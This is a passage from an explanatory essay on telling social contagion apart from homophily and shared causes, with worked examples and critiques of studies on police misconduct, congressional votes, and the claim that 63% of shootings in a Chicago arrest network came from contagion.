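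Simpson and Kirk treat this as an association, not a causal estimate. Still, homophily is less likely to explain a null result than a positive one, because like-minded colleagues on the same dangerous beat should resemble each other even without contagion. Some opposing bias would have to be hiding the contagion. The data are a better reason for doubt, since the Dallas department supplied records only of misconduct it had punished. Just 51 of the 2,703 infractions in the wider 2010–2014 disciplinary data were crimes such as assault or fraud. Most were administrative, with breaches of sick-leave policy among the most common. The study is decent evidence that officers don't pick up this sort of rule-breaking from colleagues who respond to the same emergency call, but it provides little evidence about whether long-term partners teach each other to beat suspects.

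### Matching people who look alike

When nobody has assigned the contacts, researchers can try to imitate an experiment by comparing people with similar recorded characteristics. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) did this in a study that followed 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messaging. They used 46 recorded characteristics to estimate each user's chance of having a friend who had adopted a new mobile service. They then paired users who had such a friend with users who had the same estimated chance but no such friend, and compared how many in each group adopted the service next.

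They concluded that earlier methods had overestimated influence by 300 to 700%, and that homophily accounted for more than half of the apparent contagion. This is strong evidence that the simpler methods are misleading, but the effect that remains after matching measures influence only if the 46 characteristics leave out nothing important.

In the two-type population, homophily alone produces a ratio of 1.54, and much of that bias can survive matching. Suppose researchers use a questionnaire that identifies a person's type correctly 80% of the time, and match each person whose contact had an event to someone with the same result whose contact had none. The risk is 24.6% in the first group and 19.1% in the second, a ratio of 1.29. Matching on a fairly good measure of the hidden trait has therefore removed less than half of the spurious excess. If the remaining homophily still biases the estimate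 upwards, as it does here, matching gives an upper limit on contagion, which is especially useful when it is low.

Newer weighting methods rely on the same assumption. Liu estimates how adopting a service for texting local officials affects political participation in 16 Ugandan villages, where 135 of the 3,018 residents studied had adopted it. Community leaders had almost twice as many ties as other residents, so having friends who used the service partly reflected being a leader. Liu's method models both who adopts and how ties form, and averages over the networks that could have arisen. It works only if the data include every trait that jointly drives ties, adoption and participation. Liu concedes that this is a strong requirement for social ties. The method also isn't designed to separate contagion from the other ways a neighbour's adoption might matter.

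### Reading the hidden trait from the network

Homophily creates the confounding, but it also makes the network informative about the hidden trait. If people with similar temperaments befriend each other, the pattern of friendships contains information about who has which temperament. Edward McFowland and Cosma Shalizi showed in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (2023) that this information can be enough to correct for the confounding. They assumed that people belong to hidden communities, or occupy positions in a hidden space, and that these determine how likely any two people are to form a tie. A researcher can then estimate each person's community or position from the ties and include it in a regression. In linear models, the bias in the estimated influence shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

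In the two-type population, 90% of ties join people of the same type. If ties form independently, someone with ten contacts will have at least six from their own type about 99.8% of the time. So once an algorithm has found the two clusters, it can place nearly everyone with that many contacts correctly. It can then compare people of the same type whose contacts' outcomes differed by chance. A person with only one recorded contact is much harder to place, because that contact has a 10% chance of being the other type.

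This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because McFowland and Shalizi add a strong assumption that the theorem left out. They assume that the network formed in a particular way, under which people's positions in it explain all the selection. That may be reasonable for a large friendship network, but some ties have causes specific to one pair. If Amir and Carl were arrested together because of a private feud, and the same feud later gets both of them shot, the pattern of everyone else's arrests won't reveal the feud.

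The method also needs an accurate record of the ties, which few studies have. People forget contacts, and two people often disagree about whether they are friends. Hayes and Levin (2026), in *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing*, deal with this by replacing the recorded ties with estimated probabilities. Their starting point is a model in which

*Y*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁*X*ᵢ + β₂(average outcome of *i*'s contacts) + error,

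where *X*ᵢ is the person's hidden position and β₂ is the contagion effect. (They also allow for recorded traits.) They prove that, in a large network of the right kind, they can estimate β₂ without knowing exactly who is tied to whom. It is enough to average over everyone, giving more weight to people who were more likely to be contacts.

The network has to be dense enough to reveal people's positions, but too much density can ruin the estimate. When people have very many contacts, the average of their contacts' outcomes may become almost a function of their own position, and no realistic amount of data will separate the two. Hayes and Levin therefore have to assume that the network is sparse enough or that people differ greatly in how many contacts they have. Their method also can't handle surveys that cap the number of friends a person may name. More generally, if probable ties work as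 well as actual ones, the method is measuring an average influence among similar people, so it can't show whether Amir's tie to Carl matters.

As a compromise between observed and hidden traits, Liu proposes estimating people's positions from their ties and using those positions as additional covariates. Liu's argument for this applies to large groups and comes without a proof.

Starck (2026), in *Improving control over unobservables with network data*, uses homophily to control for unrecorded traits. To estimate how parental involvement affects test scores, he compares students with their friends, who are likely to have similar unrecorded ability. He reasons that if two students are friends despite having little in common on paper, they are probably alike in some way that nobody recorded. The comparison gives a larger estimate than an ordinary regression does. But his basic setting assumes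 that one student's treatment has no effect on another's outcome, which rules out that form of contagion by assumption.

### Outcomes that no friend could cause

A negative control is a comparison in which contagion is impossible but the suspected bias would still appear. A method that finds height spreading between friends, for example, must be flawed. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher's study of acne and headaches used this logic to challenge the Framingham regressions. When they let each school have its own baseline, the apparent contagion shrank towards zero and lost statistical significance, according to *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* This suggests that a shared school environment explains at least part of the apparent contagion.

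The order of contacts can also provide a negative control. *Spatiotemporal network structure among “friends of friends” reveals contagious disease process* examined a bacterial disease among zoo birds. A bird was 31% more likely to fall ill if the infection could have reached it from an infected bird through a third bird that had met both. The researchers then looked at pairs whose meetings happened in the wrong order for the infection to travel. If similarities between the birds or their cages had explained the association, it should have persisted in these pairs, but it disappeared.

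The weak point is the choice of control. A hidden taste for fast food might affect both friendships and weight but not height, and in that case finding no association between friends' heights would be false reassurance. Naoki Egami and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen have developed a version that uses two negative controls to correct the bias instead of only detecting it. One is an outcome that the contact cannot affect, and the other is a fact about the contact that cannot affect the individual. Both act like imperfect measurements of the hidden trait. A researcher has to defend both assumptions of no effect and argue that the two controls together are informative enough to stand in for the trait.

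### How strong would the hidden trait have to be?

If none of this is possible, researchers can estimate how much homophily it would take to explain the association away, rather than the exact effect. Tyler VanderWeele did this for results including Christakis and Fowler's in *Sensitivity Analysis for Contagion Effects in Social Networks* (2011). He judged the findings for obesity and quitting smoking reasonably robust, and those for happiness and loneliness somewhat less so. The supposed contagion of height, acne and headaches was easy to explain away. This partly answers the negative-control argument, because a method that gives false positives for weak associations can still be informative about strong ones.

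Clark has worked out bounds of this kind for a fixed network and two rounds of outcomes. They apply to what Clark calls the naturally connected controlled direct effect, which is defined for pairs of people who formed a tie of their own accord. The effect is the ratio of the individual's average later risk if the contact's earlier state were set to "event" to the average if it were set to "no event", with the tie and everything else in the network left as it was. Both averages are taken over all such pairs. Extending the result to strangers who are forced to become friends would require a further assumption that forced ties work like natural ones.

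The bound takes the observed ratio among linked pairs and divides it by two bias factors:

true ratio ≥ observed ratio ÷ [B(*R*₁, *S*₁) × B(*R*₀, *S*₀)], where B(*a*, *b*) = *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1).

*R*₁ and *R*₀ measure how much the hidden trait matters for the outcome. *R*₁ is the highest risk of any hidden type divided by the lowest when the contact has had an event, and *R*₀ is the same ratio when the contact has not. *S*₁ and *S*₀ measure how unevenly the types are distributed. *S*₁ is the largest factor by which any type is more common among pairs whose contact has had an event than among all linked pairs. *S*₀ is the largest factor by which any type is more common among all linked pairs than among pairs whose contact has not had an event.

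B is the largest factor by which a change in the mix of people can raise their average risk. Let the lowest risk be 1 unit and the highest *a*, and let no type's share grow by more than a factor of *b*. In the worst case, everyone has the highest risk after the change, so the average is *a*. At least 1/*b* of the people must then have had that risk before. If exactly 1/*b* did and the rest had the lowest risk, the average before was *a*/*b* + 1 − 1/*b*, or (*a* + *b* − 1)/*b*. Dividing *a* by this gives B. If the trait doesn't affect the outcome (*a* = 1) or doesn't change the mix (*b* = 1), B is 1 and no correction is needed.

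In the two-type population, high-risk people have six times the risk of low-risk people, so *R*₁ and *R*₀ are both 6. High-risk people make up 78.6% of those whose contact had an event, 43.9% of those whose contact had none, and 50% of the population, so *S*₁ is 78.6 ÷ 50 = 1.57 and *S*₀ is 50 ÷ 43.9 = 1.14. The bias factors are 1.43 and 1.11, and their product is 1.60. Dividing the association of 1.54 by 1.60 gives a bound of 0.97. Because the bound is below 1, we correctly conclude that the association is not evidence of contagion.

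The 57% figure for obesity illustrates a larger association, although it comes from a different kind of regression. A hidden trait would need all four quantities at about 1.8 to explain away a ratio of 1.57. That would require strong sorting, since *S*₁ and *S*₀ were only 1.57 and 1.14 even in a population where nine out of ten ties joined people of the same type. This fits VanderWeele's verdict. But the confidence interval for the 57% starts at 6%, and a trait with all four quantities at 1.2 is enough to explain a ratio of 1.06.

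### The 2008 bailout votes

Clark applies the method to two votes on a bank bailout in the United States House of Representatives. On 29 September 2008 the House rejected the bailout by 228 votes to 205. Four days later it passed an amended version, and 58 members switched from no to yes. Clark asks whether some of them switched because colleagues they worked with had voted yes the first time.

In this analysis, two members are contacts if one had sponsored a bill with fewer than ten cosponsors and the other was one of those cosponsors. After adjustment for both members' parties, members who first voted no had a 27.3% chance of voting yes in the second vote if their contact had first voted yes, and a 23.7% chance if their contact had first voted no. The ratio is 1.155, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 1.039. But members who work together may also share an ideology or face similar pressure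 from voters, and adjusting for party accounts for only part of these similarities.

Clark uses party as a yardstick for how strong such a hidden trait might be. If party had not been recorded, *R*₁ would be 1.54, *R*₀ 1.82, *S*₁ 1.30 and *S*₀ 1.31. For a "mild" hidden trait, each value exceeds 1 by a quarter as much as party's does, so *R*₁ is 1.135 and *S*₁ is 1.075. The first bias factor is then 1.135 × 1.075 ÷ 1.21 = 1.008. The second is 1.012, and together they make 1.021.

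| Hidden trait, compared with party | Combined bias factor | Bound on the true ratio | Lower 95% confidence limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1.155 | 1.039 |
| Mild (a quarter as strong) | 1.021 | 1.131 | 1.018 |
| Moderate (half as strong) | 1.071 | 1.079 | 0.971 |
| Strong (as strong as party) | 1.219 | 0.947 | 0.852 |

The finding holds if the hidden trait is mild. If it is moderate, the confidence limit falls below 1, so the data no longer rule out the possibility of no contagion. Two less cautious methods of computing the limit put it barely above 1, at 1.002 and 1.009. Clark considers a hidden trait as strong as party very unlikely but both the mild and moderate cases reasonable, so the conclusion changes within the range Clark finds believable.

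The yardstick is open to challenge because Clark calibrated it using the second vote, which the formal theory doesn't allow, and Clark presents the result as a demonstration. The bounds also cover only a trait that stayed fixed between the two votes, so they don't account for any new pressure that voters put on a group of closely connected members during those four days.

In Clark's simulations, this caution made real contagion harder to detect. When the hidden trait strongly affected the outcome, a test without the correction found contagion in 32% of the simulations that contained none. The correction reduced this to zero, but the corrected test detected real contagion only 2% of the time. It detected real contagion 29% of the time when the trait had a moderate effect and 68% of the time when the trait had no effect.

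## How did a study attribute most shootings in a Chicago network to contagion?

Researchers have used arrest records, despite their limits, to argue that gun violence is contagious. One study of Chicago attributed 63% of the shootings in a large network to contagion. That figure depends heavily on how the researchers separated shootings due to contagion from the rest.

### Risk by distance from a victim

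Andrew Papachristos and his colleagues had spent several years documenting a simpler pattern, a link between people's risk of being shot and their distance from gunshot victims in a social network. For a 2012 study, they started with the arrest records of verified gang members in one Boston community and built a network of 763 people around them. *EBK* (2024), a later study of gang affiliations on social media, cites the 2012 study as finding that people further from a gunshot victim in this network were less likely to become victims themselves.

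*Network exposure and homicide victimization in an African American community* (Papachristos and Wildeman, 2014) used five years of police and homicide records from a high-crime part of Chicago to link 3,718 people who had offended together. Each additional step away from a homicide victim in this network was associated with 57% lower odds of being killed. Someone three steps from a victim therefore had less than a fifth of the odds of a direct contact (0.43 × 0.43 = 0.18).

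The next study, *Tragic, but not random* (Papachristos, Wildeman and Roberto, 2015), covered nonfatal gunshot injuries across the whole city. It found that 70% of the victims were in co-offending networks that contained less than 6% of Chicago's population. A 1% increase in exposure to victims among a person's direct contacts was associated with about 1.1% higher odds of injury, and exposure to victims two or three ties away was also associated with higher odds.

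The concentration is weak evidence about contacts, because people enter such a network only by being arrested, and some of it simply reflects that arrested people are more likely to be shot. The decline with distance does concern contacts, but homophily also produces a decline. In the two-type population, where nobody's event affects anybody else, the risk is 24.6% for someone one tie from an event, 23.2% at two ties and 22.1% at three, and it keeps falling toward the population average of 17.5%. It falls because each extra tie makes it slightly less likely that the two people are of the same type.

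### Adding dates

In *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence*, Green, Horel and Papachristos (2017) also considered timing and asked whether shootings follow one another along social ties. Earlier researchers had usually modelled gun violence by location, as if it were an airborne disease that could reach anyone nearby. Green and his co-authors compared it instead to a blood-borne disease, which passes between particular people.

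The researchers had records of 1,189,225 arrests of 462,516 people in Chicago between 2006 and 2014, and of 16,399 gunshot injuries and deaths among 14,695 people. They linked two people if police had arrested both for the same incident. They kept only the largest connected component, which is the largest group in which a chain of links connects every person to every other. It contained 138,163 people, of whom 9,773, or 7%, were shot during the study. Some were shot more than once, bringing the total to just over 11,000 shootings. According to *Gun violence spreads like an infectious disease, new research finds* (Thielking, 2017), 82% of the people in the component were men, 75% were Black and 26% belonged to a gang.

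Keeping only this component meant dropping 70% of the people with arrest records. That is defensible in a study of spread along ties, because many of the people dropped had few ties or none. But the 30% who remained suffered about three quarters of the shootings among everyone arrested, a rate roughly seven times that of the people dropped. People with many arrests have had many chances to be arrested with somebody else, so membership of the component probably reflects a person's own record as well as their contacts.

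### The model

Green and his co-authors used a self-exciting model, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. Reinhart (2017), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, sets out the version for the Chicago network. At time *t*, the rate at which person *k* becomes a gunshot victim is

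λₖ(*t*) = μ(*t*) + Σ (α / *d*ᵢₖ²) × β exp(−β(*t* − *t*ᵢ)).

The rate λₖ(*t*) is roughly the chance that *k* becomes a victim on a given day. The background rate μ(*t*) rises and falls with the seasons. The sum runs over every earlier shooting *i* whose victim is within three ties of *k*. The date of that shooting is *t*ᵢ, and *d*ᵢₖ is the number of ties on the shortest path from its victim to *k*.

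The contagion depends on two parameters, α and β. The last factor, β exp(−β(*t* − *t*ᵢ)), spreads a shooting's influence over time. It is largest right after the shooting, decays exponentially, and adds up to 1 over the long run. α is therefore the number of extra shootings that one shooting is expected to cause for each direct contact. The expected number is α/4 for someone two ties away, α/9 for someone three ties away, and zero for anyone further away.

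In the small network from the car theft, the bar fight and the shoplifting, Amir and Dina are both tied to Carl, and Bea is tied to Amir. If α is 0.01 and the average delay, 1/β, is 100 days (both numbers are invented), Amir's daily risk rises by 1 in 10,000 right after Carl is shot. A hundred days later, the extra risk has fallen to about 1 in 27,000. Bea's extra risk starts at 1 in 40,000 and fades at the same rate.

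### How a victim gets an "infector"

Nobody observes whether a shooting came from the background or from contagion, so the researchers used a rule, which Reinhart describes. For each shooting, they compared the victim's background rate at that moment with the sum of the contagion terms, and attributed the shooting to whichever was larger. If the contagion sum was larger, they called the earlier victim who had contributed most to it the "infector". The term does not refer to the person who fired the gun.

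Suppose the background rate in the small network is 1 in 100,000 a day, which is close to the average implied by the shootings that the study attributed to the background. Carl's contribution to Amir's risk stays above that level for 230 days. If Amir is shot on day 229, the rule attributes the shooting to contagion and identifies Carl as the infector. On day 231, the same shooting would be attributed to the background, although the model's estimate of Carl's contribution would hardly have changed. For Bea, the cut-off comes after 92 days.

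Under this rule, 7,016 shootings, or 63%, counted as contagion. The rule attributes each shooting entirely to the source with the larger rate, even when the split is 51 to 49. Reinhart contrasts it with the probabilistic approach, which divides each event in proportion to the two rates. The two methods can give very different totals. If contagion supplied just over half the rate in each of the 7,016 cases and almost none in the others, a proportional count would be about 32%. If it supplied nearly all the rate in those cases and almost half in the others, the count would be about 82%. The 63% is consistent with either total, so it is not the model's estimate of how many shootings contagion produced.

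*The Contagiousness of Police Violence*, a later working paper by Horel, Papachristos, Campbell and colleagues, took the proportional approach to shootings by Chicago police officers. It added up the probabilities and concluded that contagion contributed to 141 of 488 shootings, or 29%. This figure comes from a different network and a different kind of shooting, so it cannot be used to correct the 63%.

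### Cascades and delays

Linking every victim to an infector produces family trees of shootings, which Green and colleagues call cascades. They found 680 cascades of more than one person, the largest with 469 people, and reported an average of 2.7 people per cascade.

That average seems to include lone shootings. Every shooting that the rule assigned to the background starts a new cascade, which makes about 4,100 cascades for roughly 11,100 shootings, or 2.7 shootings each. On that count, about 3,400 of the cascades were single shootings, and the other 680 averaged about 11 shootings each. The average also isn't further evidence for the 63%, because it can be calculated from that figure. If 63% of shootings descend from an earlier one, the other 37% each start a cascade, and 1 ÷ 0.37 is 2.7.

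Chicago magazine's *How Violence Cascades Through Chicago* explains that cascades reflect a general rise in risk and need not be chains of revenge shootings. The data list victims and dates, and the study inferred each link in a cascade from how close two victims were in the network and how close in time they were shot.

Victims were shot an average of 125 days after their infectors, with a median of 83 days. Papachristos told the magazine that this interval is "actually very important", because it suggests that the people around a victim are in severe danger for three or four months. That may well be right, and it would help outreach workers decide where to go each week. But the interval was calculated from infectors chosen by a rule, not from observed transmission. The rule picks out earlier victims who were both close and recent, so it favours short delays. A recent victim will also often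 be nearby whether or not shootings are contagious. If 200 people lie within three ties of somebody, one of them becomes a gunshot victim about every six months at the component's average rate.

### Picking out the next victims

The researchers also tested how well the model identified victims. For each day, they ranked everyone in the component by predicted risk and counted how many of that day's victims were in the top 1%, about 1,380 people. They compared the contagion model with one based on demographic factors such as age, sex and neighbourhood, and with one that combined the two.

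| Model | Victims in the daily top 1% | Share of all victims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contagion and demographics | 728 | 6.5% |
| Contagion only | 589 | 5.3% |
| Demographics only | 475 | 4.3% |

Picking 1% of people at random each day would have caught about 110 victims, so all three models did much better than chance. The combined model caught 53% more victims than the model based on demographics alone, but it still missed more than nine in ten. Over the study's roughly 3,000 days, it flagged people about four million times and caught 728 victims, or one for every 5,700 flags.

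Homophily alone can make contacts' records predictive, so the contagion model's success in this contest isn't evidence of contagion. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) built their own forecasting model for Chicago in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*. They credit the 2017 study with a "seminal insight" about the value of network measures for prevention, but point out that its predictions relied on ties that had not yet appeared in the data. Suppose someone shot Carl in 2008 and Dina in 2009, and police first arrested the two together in 2012. The 2017 study's network links them throughout, so Carl's injury raises Dina's predicted risk in 2008, even though nobody making a forecast that year could have known about the tie.

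The network was treated as fixed on the reasoning that people arrested together have usually known each other for some time. That is plausible for many pairs, and it might justify using late ties to study how violence spread, but a forecaster can't use ties from arrests that haven't happened yet. The shootings may also have helped to create some ties. If two victims drew more police attention after being shot, or joined the same group for protection, they became more likely to be arrested together. Looking only at tied pairs would then make one victim's injury seem to predict the other's. Deaths have the opposite effect, because people who have been killed cannot form new ties. The net effect on the 63% is unknown.

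Heller and colleagues also object that Green and his co-authors tested the model's accuracy on the same data they used to fit it. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit quirks of its data that will not recur, which makes it look more accurate than it is. This is probably a smaller problem for the contagion model than the use of future ties, because the model has only a few parameters and more than 11,000 shootings to fit. Future ties would give it an unfair advantage however few parameters it had.

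### Could homophily explain the pattern?

Green and his co-authors knew that homophily and confounding might produce a similar pattern, so they ran simulated experiments. They concluded that "homophily and confounding were insufficient explanations for the data", which left contagion as the more likely explanation.

The statistician Andrew Gelman was unconvinced by this step. Even if homophily and confounding do not explain the whole pattern, they may still explain part of it, so the study was not justified in attributing all of it to contagion.

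We can add a little contagion to the two-type population without changing its homophily. A contact's event now raises everyone's risk by a tenth, from 30% to 33% for high-risk people and from 5% to 5.5% for the rest. About 1,900 of the 7,000 people whose contact had an event now have one too, and their risk is 1.70 times that of people whose contact had no event. A simulation with homophily alone gives a ratio of 1.54, so a researcher who ran it would rightly conclude that homophily doesn't fully explain the higher ratio.

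If she attributes the whole difference between the two groups to contagion, she will blame it for about 780 of the 1,900 events, or 41%. The true number is about 170, or 9%. Her test correctly detected contagion, but her estimate of its size is more than four times the true number.

Horel and colleagues ran a test of this sort in their study of police shootings. They linked two officers if both appeared on the same civilian complaint, and found that shootings by linked officers were on average 739 days apart. Then they randomly shuffled the shooting dates among the officers who had fired, 10,000 times, keeping the officers and their links the same. After shuffling, the average gap was 993 days. The researchers argue that if officers who are quick to shoot merely tend to work together, that should affect which officers shoot but not when, so shuffling the dates should not change the average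 gap.

The researchers repeated the shuffle, this time exchanging dates only between similar officers, such as those of the same race or district. The average gap was 957 days within districts and between 981 and 994 days within groups defined by race, gender or number of shootings. These fixed differences between officers therefore do not explain the short gaps.

This is decent evidence against one form of homophily, in which hidden traits make some officers more dangerous than others by a constant amount. Horel and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect an unrecorded cause linked to the timing of the shootings. Suppose a group of officers spent 2010 and 2011 together on an aggressive team that the department then broke up. Their shootings would cluster in those two years even if no officer's shooting affected another's. Like the simulation in the two-type population, a shuffle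 can show that something besides stable traits affects the shootings, but it doesn't measure how much.

The contagion term for Chicago's civilian network may contain more than contagion for another reason. Because μ(*t*) is the same for everyone, lasting differences in people's own risk can end up in that term. *Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (Loeffler and Flaxman, 2016) describes telling an uneven background from genuine spread as a long-standing difficulty.

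### What the 63% means

Gelman also said that he did not know what it meant to call 63% of the shootings "attributable" to contagion. Literally, it means only that in 63% of the shootings, according to the fitted model, recent shootings near the victim in the network added more to the victim's rate of being shot than the seasonal background did. The result does show that shootings clustered in the network and over time far more than the seasons alone would explain.

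As Shalizi and Thomas showed, the data alone cannot establish whether the figure is the share of shootings that would not have happened without an earlier one. If it is, preventing one of the roughly 4,100 initial shootings would prevent 1.7 others on average, because 7,016 shootings descended from them. If homophily produced the whole pattern, preventing an initial shooting would prevent no others.

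Green's own account of the mechanism makes it even harder to read the result as causal. He told Thielking that someone who spends time with a friend who has just been shot is "now being exposed to the risk factors that led to me being shot". Suppose Carl has enemies who will fire at him in a crowd. Amir is in danger whenever he stands next to Carl, even if the enemies' earlier shots missed. Carl's injury is then a sign of Amir's risk, not a cause of it. Giving Carl a bulletproof vest would not protect Amir, but staying away from Carl would help him a good deal. The danger comes from an environment the friends share, which may be just as deadly as contagion but calls for a different remedy.

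Poverty, guns and other causes could contribute to more than the 37% of shootings left after the model attributes 63% to contagion. The model adds a contagion term to a background term, so the two shares have to sum to 100%, but a shooting often depends on both kinds of cause. A quarrel may turn into a shooting only because an earlier shooting made both men carry guns and because guns were easy to get. Preventing either condition would have prevented the injury, so the injury could be attributed in full to each. *Letter to the Editor* (2018), written in response to a different article on violence as an epidemic, welcomes programmes that try to change norms such as retaliation. It argues that they will not reduce violence substantially unless economic oppression, failing schools and structural racism receive central attention, which could be true even if the contagion share is high.

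Press coverage was divided on how much the study had shown. The epidemiologist Charles Branas, who wrote an accompanying editorial, told Thielking that it was one of the first to "prove gun violence functions like a disease". Mozes (2017), in *Gun violence may be 'contagious,' study suggests*, wrote that the study had not definitively proved contagion, which is the safer description. The Yale Daily News reported that the model had predicted 63.1% of the shootings, but that figure is the share the model attributed to contagion after the event, not the share it forecast. Even with the help of future ties, the 1% of people whom the best model ranked highest each day included 6.5% of the victims.

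In presenting the study, Green and his co-authors recommended offering likely victims preventive social services, "not additional police surveillance", and warned that lists of supposedly dangerous people inherit the biases of past policing. Green's examples of services were mental health care, education, housing and job training. As with counselling for Ian, the value of such help doesn't depend on the 63% being right. Green also stressed in an interview with Communications of the ACM that the study was about who gets shot, not who does the shooting. The model predicts whether a person will be shot, so a high score doesn't estimate the chance that this person will shoot somebody else.

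## Can the timing of shootings distinguish spread from a shared background?

The test that shuffled the dates of police shootings in Chicago relied on the idea that a fixed trait affects who shoots, but not when. Likewise, recklessness can explain why gunmen eventually hit both Amir and Carl, but not why they hit them in the same month. An earlier shooting is an obvious explanation for the close timing.

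But feuds and hot summers are also temporary, like the aggressive police team in the earlier example, and can produce bursts of shootings even if no shooting causes another.

### A feud that lasts sixty days

Suppose a neighbourhood normally has one shooting every ten days, or about six in sixty days. Then two groups of men start a feud. For sixty days they shoot at each other whenever they meet, which triples the neighbourhood's total to about 18 shootings. Nobody shoots in response to an earlier shooting, so if one shooting had been prevented, the other 17 would still have happened.

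One shooting still helps to predict another, because a shooting is a sign that the feud is on. If the feud takes up 60 days of a 360-day year, the year has about 48 shootings, 18 of them during the feud. Right after a randomly chosen shooting, the rate averages 0.175 a day, about 30% above the year's average.

Now suppose there is no feud, but shootings spread, with each triggering two thirds of another on average. The six ordinary shootings lead to four more, those lead to about 2.7 more, and so on, for a total of 6 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 18. In general, if each event triggers an average of *m* others and *m* is below 1, each background event starts a cluster that averages 1/(1 − *m*) events, including itself. Here that average is three, so preventing one of the six ordinary shootings would also prevent two others on average.

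A self-exciting model divides the 18 shootings between background and triggering, and the division depends on how much the researcher allows the background rate to vary. If the rate is fixed at one shooting every ten days, the model has to count the other 12 as triggered. If the rate can triple for sixty days, the background can account for all 18. The Chicago network model's background rate varied by season, so it could rise during a hot summer but not in response to a feud among a dozen people.

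More precise timing can sometimes distinguish spread from a shared background. At the feud's rate of 0.3 shootings a day, the chance that another shooting follows within ten minutes by coincidence is about 1 in 480. If a tenth of all shootings were followed by another that quickly, a sixty-day feud could not explain it. But if shootings triggered others after a month or two, the dates would look much like those of the feud. Timing is most useful when the supposed spread is much faster than any change in the background.

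### Why clustering tests reject chance either way

The Knox test, introduced in 1964, counts the pairs of events that are close in both place and time. If the count is too high to be explained by chance, researchers reject the hypothesis that place and time are unrelated. Jerry Ratcliffe and George Rengert applied the test to shootings in Philadelphia and found more shootings than expected within two weeks and one block of an earlier one.

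Contagion produces such an excess, but so does a feud, because its shootings share a neighbourhood and a period. In *Is Gun Violence Contagious?*, the criminologist Charles Loeffler and the statistician Seth Flaxman point out that researchers designed these tests to detect departures from complete randomness, not to tell one kind of clustering from another.

The test also doesn't show the distances and times over which shootings cluster. For gunfire in Washington, D.C., the *p*-value was 0.001 or less both when "close" meant within 134 metres and 11 minutes and when it meant within 2 kilometres and 14 days. Every pair inside the narrow limits is also inside the wide ones, so very local bursts can make both results significant.

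### Ten minutes and 126 metres

To separate background from triggering, Loeffler and Flaxman used data from microphones across parts of Washington, which locate a gunshot by comparing when its sound reaches each one. Police data miss most illegal gunfire because witnesses report at most a quarter to a third of it. In 2011 the police recorded 577 firearm assaults, while the microphones recorded 6,668 gunshot events. The researchers removed holiday periods and merged shots less than a minute and 100 metres apart, which left 9,410 shootings from 2010 to 2012.

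They modelled the rate of shootings at place *x* and time *t* as

λ(*x*, *t*) = *m*₀ μ₁(*x*) μ₂(*t*) + θ Σ *f*(*t* − *t*ᵢ) *g*(*x* − *x*ᵢ).

The first term is the background, a smoothed map of shootings (μ₁) multiplied by a smoothed citywide history (μ₂) and weighted by *m*₀. The second term is the triggering term. It has the same exponential decay over time (*f*) as the Chicago network model, but uses distance on the map (*g*) instead of the number of ties. The parameter θ is the average number of further shootings that one shooting triggers.

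The estimate of θ was 0.13 further shootings per shooting, with an average delay of 10 minutes and a distance scale of 126 metres. The background weight *m*₀ was 0.87. At this θ, a hundred shootings would trigger 13 more, and those 13 would trigger one or two, for a total of about 115. Emergency calls about gunfire gave similar results, with a θ of 0.15 and a delay of 9 minutes. Loeffler and Flaxman conclude that the triggering resembles a single gunfight and gives little support to the idea that violence spreads like an infection.

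A sixty-day feud can't explain pairs of shootings ten minutes apart, so there is good evidence for some very fast process, but that process may not be contagion. Two men who arrive at a party intending to shoot may fire five minutes apart without the first shot provoking the second. Their quarrel is a shared cause of both shootings, like a feud but much shorter.

The study is weaker evidence against slow contagion. Its model has a single rate of decay, so it can't describe both a strong effect that lasts minutes and a weak one that lasts months. If contagion raised the whole city's rate over several weeks, the smoothed citywide history would also rise, and the model would count the increase as background.

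Loeffler and Flaxman find it intriguing that their 87/13 split nearly matches a police report on homicide motives in Washington, in which 14% of the killings were retaliatory. The match is probably a coincidence, because revenge can take days or months, while the model's 13% consists almost entirely of shootings that followed another within minutes.

### How smooth should the background be?

The holidays that the researchers removed show how a shared cause can look like triggering. The days around New Year and the Fourth of July accounted for 36% of all recorded shootings, many of them presumably celebratory. With those days included, θ rose from 0.13 to 0.43, and the average delay rose from 10 to 19 minutes. People who fire into the air at midnight on New Year's Eve do so because it is midnight. But the researchers had smoothed the citywide history over 14 days, so their background couldn't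 rise and fall in one night, and the model treated much of the celebration as triggering. They could remove the holidays because the dates are known, but nobody has a list of dates for feuds.

The more closely the modelled background follows the shootings, the less the model attributes to triggering, from every burst when the background is flat to nothing when it follows every shooting. The background can't be chosen by best fit because, as Reinhart explains in a review, maximising the fit would shrink the smoothing width to zero and put a spike at each event. One remedy is to choose the width that best predicts each event from earlier ones. This is sensible for forecasting, but it can't show whether a month-long surge came from a background feud or a chain of revenge.

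Loeffler and Flaxman checked other smoothing widths, from 0.5 to 1.6 kilometres and from half a day to 14 days. The estimated delay stayed between 12 and 20 minutes and the distance between 130 and 210 metres, which supports their estimate of the scale of the triggering. But they don't give θ for these runs, so we can't tell how much the 0.13 depends on smoothing. They also didn't try smoothing the background over more than 14 days, where slower triggering would have been most likely to appear.

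### Flags and boosts

Criminologists have a similar debate about why some houses are burgled repeatedly. Something about a house may attract burglars, which "flags" it, or one burglary may "boost" the risk of another, perhaps because the burglar comes back. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2018), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, draw a causal graph in which a risk factor affects crime both last month and this month, and last month's crime affects this month's. Ian's temperament and his jumps on two successive days are related in the same way. Leaving the risk factor out of the analysis leads to an overestimate of the boost, while leaving out the boost distorts the estimate of the risk factor's effect.

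They demonstrated both errors with simulated crimes on a grid. In one simulation, a real risk factor was present only in a central square, but boosting caused some crime just outside it. An ordinary regression then estimated a positive effect for a harmless feature that surrounded the square. In simulations with two real risk factors, stronger boosting pushed the estimated effects of both towards zero.

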